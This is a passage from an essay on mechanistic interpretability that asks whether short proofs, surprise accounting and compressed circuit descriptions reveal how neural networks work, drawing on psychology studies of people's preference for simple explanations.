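The ρ-set account also explains an earlier finding by Chughtai and colleagues, and this supports the account better than its proof length alone does. Two of the matrix representations have the same dimension, but networks learn one of them much more often. The smallest ρ-set for the common one has five vectors, and a full circuit needs a neuron for each of the 5² = 25 pairs. The smallest ρ-set for the rarer one has ten vectors, so a full circuit needs 100 neurons. Ranking all the representations by the size of their smallest ρ-set, from smallest to largest, gives the order in which networks favour them. In this task, unlike the parity task described earlier, training seems to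 favour mechanisms with fewer neurons.

### Surprise accounting

Proofs have two scores in different units, computation and accuracy. The Alignment Research Center's *surprise accounting* measures heuristic explanations in bits alone:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

The first term counts the coincidences identified in the explanation, or equivalently its free parameters. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour would still seem to someone who knew the explanation. This resembles a two-part code but describes something different.

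The Alignment Research Center illustrates the method with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. Its upper and lower halves receive the same eight inputs, and a final OR gate combines their results. The circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible input combinations. Without an explanation, each output seems equally likely to be TRUE or FALSE, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

Stating that the last gate is an OR takes one bit. An OR of two random inputs is TRUE three quarters of the time, so each output now carries log₂(4/3), or about 0.415, bits. The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a regular pattern, which takes another 15 bits to state, one for each pair of corresponding wires. Given this pattern, the two halves are more likely to disagree, and the chance of TRUE rises to about 78%. Stating that the lower half has an OR wherever the upper half has an AND, and vice versa, takes seven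 more bits. The lower half is therefore the exact negation of the upper half, so the OR of the two is always TRUE.

| Explanation | Bits in the explanation | Bits remaining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the swapped ANDs and ORs | 23 | 0 | 23 |

On its own, the pattern of NOT gates lowers the total by less than a tenth of a bit, but it is an essential part of the final explanation. A researcher who added one fact at a time and kept only those that clearly helped might have stopped before finding that explanation.

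Under a two-part code for the outputs alone, the best explanation would be "always TRUE", which is shorter than 23 bits but does not describe the circuit. Surprise accounting evaluates explanations of why these particular gates produce that result. But it still depends on a choice of code, because the example assumes that each gate was equally likely to be an AND or an OR. If 90% of gates in such circuits were ORs, specifying that a gate is an OR would take only 0.15 bits.

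The method's rule is to stop looking for a better explanation once the total surprise is no greater than the amount of selection that went into producing the behaviour, because there is then no reason to expect one. By this standard, a lookup table is a good enough explanation of memorised facts if no other explanation has a lower total.

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, applies this standard to trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. One ten-parameter network finds the smaller of two numbers, with an error rate of about 1 in 13,000. Its explanation takes about 40 bits. Fourteen bits give the signs and rough sizes of the parameters, and four record which of two coefficients is larger in each of four regions. The other 22 record that two pairs of coefficients are equal to within one part in 2,048, a coincidence that takes 11 bits per pair to specify.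 Training plausibly had to supply about 40 bits of selection, so the researchers consider the network fully understood.

The researchers think they more or less understand a network with 32 parameters that finds the second-largest of three numbers. They have not managed to understand the largest network they tried, which has 432 parameters and finds the second-largest of ten. Five of its 16 neurons keep track of quantities such as the largest number so far, or the largest with one number left out. The researchers extended this idea to build a network by hand that is 99% accurate, compared with 95.3% for the trained one. But the handmade network needs 22 neurons, and they could not match most of the trained network's neurons to it. A neat algorithm that fits part of a network may therefore not describe the rest.

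### Attempts at larger networks

Researchers had to write the early compact proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a more general method based on a *crosscoder*, a sparse autoencoder that describes several layers with one set of features. The proof goes through the network layer by layer. If a layer can multiply an incoming error by at most K, then

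error after the layer ≤ K × error before it + new error from the layer.

The error bound can become very loose in a deep network. If each layer can double the error it receives (K = 2) and adds a new error of 0.01, the bound after ten layers is about 10.2, even if the real errors mostly cancel.

The researchers tried the approach on a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. They got informative bounds for single MLP layers but no useful guarantee for the whole model. Part of the error comes from nonlinear interactions between features that feed into the same neuron. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature supplied about 30% of a neuron's total input from features. Adding a penalty on the other features raised this share to 60% and reduced the accuracy of the reconstructed activations only slightly. When the researchers kept only the strongest feature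 at each neuron in the middle layer, a crosscoder with a moderate penalty retained 63% of its performance, compared with 10% for one without the penalty.

The Alignment Research Center has moved toward estimating a network's behaviour from its structure at least as accurately as random sampling would with the same amount of computation. According to the talk *Low probability estimation*, the team now works on simpler networks with random weights. Even matching random sampling would be a major breakthrough for the 432-parameter network in *AlgZoo*.

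The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* predicts that an explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, and that an algorithm, rather than a person, would use it. Such an explanation could leave very little surprise without helping anyone understand the network.

### Does a short proof reveal the mechanism?

A short proof shows that the network has some structure that makes its accuracy easier to check. Its value as evidence about the mechanism depends on which structure it uses. The ρ-set verifier compares the real weights with those of a network that implements the explanation exactly, so a tight bound is strong evidence that the real network works in nearly the same way. The cubic proof for the network that finds the largest of four numbers relies mainly on a property of the architecture, so it reveals much less about what the network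 learned, even though it saves far more computation.

The crosscoder experiments raise a similar doubt, because changing the penalty changed the features used to describe the same language model. Features that are easier to reason about separately could lead to shorter proofs, but this alone doesn't make them closer to the steps the model takes. Compressible weights can also shorten a proof without revealing what the network uses them for.

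A proof that a network is accurate can leave out part of how the network works. In the "A or B" network described earlier, two nodes each copy the input X. To prove that the output always equals X, we need only three facts: A is 1 when X is 1, and both A and B are 0 when X is 0. Unlike the circuit {A}, the proof has to include B, because B could make the output wrong when X is 0. But it doesn't include B's value when X is 1, so it would be equally valid for a network in which B is always 0, and it doesn't show that B is a backup. Exchanging A and B gives an equally short proof, so choosing the shortest proof leaves the same tie as choosing the smallest circuit.

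A proof could settle the matter if it covered interventions as well as ordinary inputs. The algorithms in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* can certify that a circuit in a vision model agrees with the full model throughout a continuous range of inputs, or while patched activations vary over a continuous range. The circuit {A} would fail the second test, as it failed the earlier interventions on B.

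## Short descriptions and what people find simple

A shorter description can be harder to follow. The formula (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B) computes XOR with four gates of three kinds. Four gates of one kind, NAND, can also compute XOR. A NAND gate outputs false only when both its inputs are true. The first gate takes A and B, the second takes A and the first gate's output, the third takes B and the first gate's output, and the fourth takes the outputs of the second and third.

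XOR can be built from four NAND gates, or from an OR, a NAND and an AND. In a code that lists each gate's kind and inputs, the all-NAND circuit takes about 14 bits and the mixed one about 18, because gates need no label when they are all the same kind. But most readers can see that the mixed circuit computes "at least one, and not both", which is XOR, while few could say why the all-NAND circuit works without going through all four combinations of inputs.

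### Two costs of an explanation

Gauderis and colleagues allow for this by splitting an explanation's description length in two:

L = L_rep + L_int.

The *representation cost*, L_rep, is the measure described earlier, the number of bits needed to write down the model's wiring diagram and each distinct part. The *interpretation cost*, L_int, is the number of bits needed to match those parts to concepts a person already has. L_int depends on the reader, so an engineer who works with NAND gates every day would need fewer bits than most people.

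Suppose a researcher replaces a decomposition M with a shorter one, M′. The total length does not increase if and only if

L_rep(M) − L_rep(M′) ≥ L_int(M′) − L_int(M).

A shorter decomposition helps only if it saves more bits than it adds in interpretation, a condition Gauderis and colleagues call the *parsimony criterion*. The NAND version of XOR saves about four bits, so it is the better explanation only if interpreting NAND gates takes fewer extra bits than that.

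The criterion just rearranges the definition, and it is hard to apply because there is no accepted way to measure the interpretation cost. In the earlier example of a model that scores animals and colours, separating the two pathways saved 80 bits. Gauderis and colleagues say this doesn't raise the interpretation cost. That is plausible, since separate pathways are easier to think about than entangled ones, but they didn't measure it. They also warn that ordinary description length assumes a reader with unlimited computing power, which people don't have.

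The sum of the two lengths in the formula is only an upper limit on the length of the shortest explanation in human terms, so a lower sum doesn't guarantee a shorter explanation. The sum could fall from 2,000 bits to 1,800 while the shortest explanation grew from 1,200 to 1,300.

### When compression guarantees a better explanation

Gauderis and colleagues prove that compression always satisfies the criterion if, whenever the code gives one decomposition a shorter description than another, people find the first at least as easy to interpret. Compression then can't make a decomposition harder to interpret. The proof is short, but finding such a code is hard. Checking that a code meets the condition requires knowing at least how different decompositions rank by how hard people find them to interpret. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that the simple code in the animal and colour example doesn't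 meet the condition.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *weak principle of explanatory optimism* gives one reason to think a suitable code exists. This conjecture holds, roughly, that people can understand most of the important behaviour of an intelligent system if the knowledge behind that behaviour is not too complex. The intuition is that a model often succeeds by using the same regularities that people use to understand the task. A researcher who believes this can give short codes to structures people seem to find readable, such as sparse or hierarchical ones.

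A researcher who doubts the conjecture can still use the code in the hope that it works. Gauderis and colleagues stress that their proofs don't assume the conjecture. They argue that if a model's parts have no simpler interpretation, the search for a shorter decomposition will fail and reveal this. But that is true only if the code tracks what people find difficult. Otherwise, the search could succeed and return something like the NAND circuit.

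Even a perfect code of this kind would only rank decompositions by readability. It would favour true explanations only if explanations that people find simple were more likely to be true, a question psychologists have studied in other settings.

### One disease or two

In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) asked students to diagnose an alien with two symptoms. One disease causes both symptoms, and two other diseases cause one each. When the students knew nothing about how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease as the most satisfying explanation. That choice is reasonable if the diseases are about equally common. If each disease independently affects one alien in 100, an alien is 100 times as likely to have the single disease as to have both of the others.

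In a second experiment, 144 students also learned how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. In the most extreme version, 50 had the single disease, while 610 and 620 had the other two, which made the pair about ten times as likely. Even so, 39% chose the single disease, compared with 67% when the pair was twice as likely. Overall, the students answered as if, before considering the numbers, they had thought the single disease about four times as likely as the pair.

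Most of these participants could have worked out the right answer, since 69% solved a problem that required the same kind of calculation, but they may not have thought to do it. When Lombrozo told another group how many aliens had each pair of diseases, 17% chose the single disease, compared with 61% of those who had to work it out for themselves. People therefore seem to use the preference for one cause as a substitute for missing information about probability, and mostly stop relying on it when they are given that information.

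A preference for simple explanations can also distort memory. In another experiment, students saw pictures of healthy and sick aliens instead of numbers. A single disease affected about 7% of the aliens. When a pair of diseases was the explanation twice as likely to be true, students who still chose the single disease remembered its frequency as 19% on average, compared with 8% among those who chose the pair. A researcher who has settled on a simple circuit might overrate the evidence for it in the same way, although diagnosing aliens is very different from studying a network.

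### When people prefer more causes

Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, found that people judge simpler causes to be more common but more complex causes to be more likely to produce the effects. They asked participants about elves who might have one disease that can cause two symptoms, or two diseases that can cause one symptom each. Participants answered on a scale from −5, favouring one disease, to 5, favouring two. The problem contained no numbers to support either answer. When asked which kind of elf they would be more likely to pick at random, participants favoured one disease (average −2.19). When asked which kind was more likely to develop both symptoms, they favoured two (average 1.41).

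People seem to assume that an explanation with fewer causes is more probable before considering the evidence, and that one with more causes fits the evidence better. These assumptions concern the prior and the likelihood in Bayes' rule, respectively.

The strength of the first assumption depended on the subject. The average was −1.11 for physical systems such as ultraviolet waves, −0.75 for artefacts such as robots and clocks, and 0.08 for social situations such as teamwork in volleyball. A language model is an artefact that writes like a person, so a researcher's preference for simple explanations of it could depend on whether they compare it to other artefacts or to people.

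Preferences also depend on how the causes work together. Liquin and Lombrozo tested 544 adults and found the strongest preference for simplicity when participants chose between one cause of two effects and a separate cause for each. The preference was modest when two causes had to act together to produce one effect, and it reversed when either cause alone would have been enough. In the "A or B" network described earlier, the reversed preference would favour the correct circuit, {A, B}.

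People may judge an explanation's simplicity by something other than its number of parts. *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* uses the term *node simplicity* for the total number of causes in an explanation, which is also how researchers usually measure a circuit's simplicity. Another measure counts only the causes that the explanation leaves unexplained. By that measure, an explanation in which one detector sets off a chain of twenty neurons is simpler than an explanation with five unrelated detectors, even though it has many more parts.

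People often want more detail in explanations of everyday events. *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching* (Lim and Oppenheimer, 2020) proposes that people want an explanation to be about as complex as the event. In one study, 286 people read about events such as a university's successful year, described with either one detail or three. They expected a satisfying explanation to be more complex when the description had three details (5.59 on a nine-point scale) than when it had one (4.95).

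In a later study, 523 people rated explanations that earlier participants had written. Each extra point of complexity raised satisfaction by 0.52 points for events with three details and 0.24 points for events with one. So people liked more complex explanations even for the simpler events, in addition to showing the matching effect.

Lim and Oppenheimer also describe earlier experiments with questions such as why China's population had not fallen under its one-child policy. People preferred answers that combined two sets of reasons to answers with only one. A combined answer can't be more likely to be entirely true than either of its halves, so these ratings measure something other than probability.

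### Does the preference track truth?

*How Occam's razor guides human decision-making* (Piasini, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared people's preference for simplicity with the best possible one. On each trial, 202 participants saw ten dots scattered around a hidden point and judged which of two shapes contained that point. If the dots are equally close to a single spot and a line, the Occam factor makes the spot the better guess, because the line could have produced dots in many other places.

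People favoured the less flexible shape, but by the wrong amount. They were 4.66 times as sensitive as the ideal to the number of free parameters (none for a spot, one for a line), but only 0.23 times as sensitive as the ideal to the overall range of possibilities a shape allows. Those whose sensitivity to free parameters was furthest from the ideal tended to make the most mistakes.

Piasini and colleagues then asked 201 other people to pick the shape closest to the centre of the dots. Flexibility is irrelevant to this question, so a preference for the simpler shape can only cause errors. The participants still preferred the simpler shape, and their preference was 2.29 times as strong as would have been ideal in the first task. Neural networks trained on the second task showed almost no such preference.

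People's preference for simple explanations helps when evidence is noisy, but they keep applying it when it no longer helps. Explaining a network is closer to the second situation, because the network's responses contain no noise. A researcher who finds the simpler of two circuits more convincing may be applying a habit suited to noisy evidence.

The preference for simplicity may not be specific to explanations. Jones's *Why We're Wired to Love Simple Solutions* describes seven experiments by Ori Friedman and colleagues, in which 2,820 people compared simple and complex ways of producing an outcome. The results suggest that people like simple explanations because they like efficient ways of achieving goals. Ordinary training does little to remove duplicate neurons, so a network may not perform a task in the most efficient way.

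### Do people understand smaller circuits better?

Experiments that compare the size of a network explanation with how well people understand it are hard to find. Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability". To check that their small circuits were readable, they chose three that looked simple and interpreted them by hand. Each took a researcher about a day. Their work shows that experts can read some small circuits, but it doesn't measure how understanding changes with size.

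A direct test would give people equally faithful explanations of different lengths and compare how quickly and accurately the people predict the results of new interventions. The experimenters would also need to vary the vocabulary separately from the length, because the NAND version of XOR would probably do badly despite being shorter.

### Simplicity as a practical constraint

Researchers can have good reasons to prefer short explanations even without a link between simplicity and truth. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) describes a 1999 review in which the computer scientist Pedro Domingos rejected the idea that the simpler of two models with equal training error should be expected to predict new data better. Domingos still saw a use for Occam's razor in machine learning, as a preference for models that people can comprehend. Manski notes that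 some arguments for simplicity in artificial intelligence are based on saving computation, not on simpler hypotheses being more likely to be true.

Manski also asks whether choosing by simplicity leads to good decisions. It often does when the decision is which explanation to test first. Suppose exactly one of two explanations is right, and testing the short one takes a day while testing the long one takes a week. If the short one has probability *p*, starting with it takes 1 + 7(1 − *p*) days on average, because the researcher tests the long one only if the short one fails. Starting with the long one takes 7 + *p* days on average. Starting with the short explanation is therefore faster whenever *p* is greater than 1/8, even though that explanation may well be wrong.

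A limit on length can also be part of the task. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers state in advance which questions an explanation should answer, what form it may take and how they will measure its errors. A team could decide, for example, that an explanation must fit on one page so that an auditor can check it. The team would then report how often the best one-page explanation is wrong, so that readers can see how much the limit reduces accuracy.

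Someone who chose an explanation only because it was short can still report how accurately it predicted the network's behaviour in tests. But its shortness is no reason to think that the network follows its steps rather than those of a longer explanation that passed the same tests. It is also no reason to think that the parts of the network it leaves out do nothing, or that it will do better than its rivals on interventions nobody has tried.

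For example, the six-group account of how Llama names a state capital is a convenient guide to which neurons to change, but an auditor could not use it to show that the model has no other way of reaching that answer.
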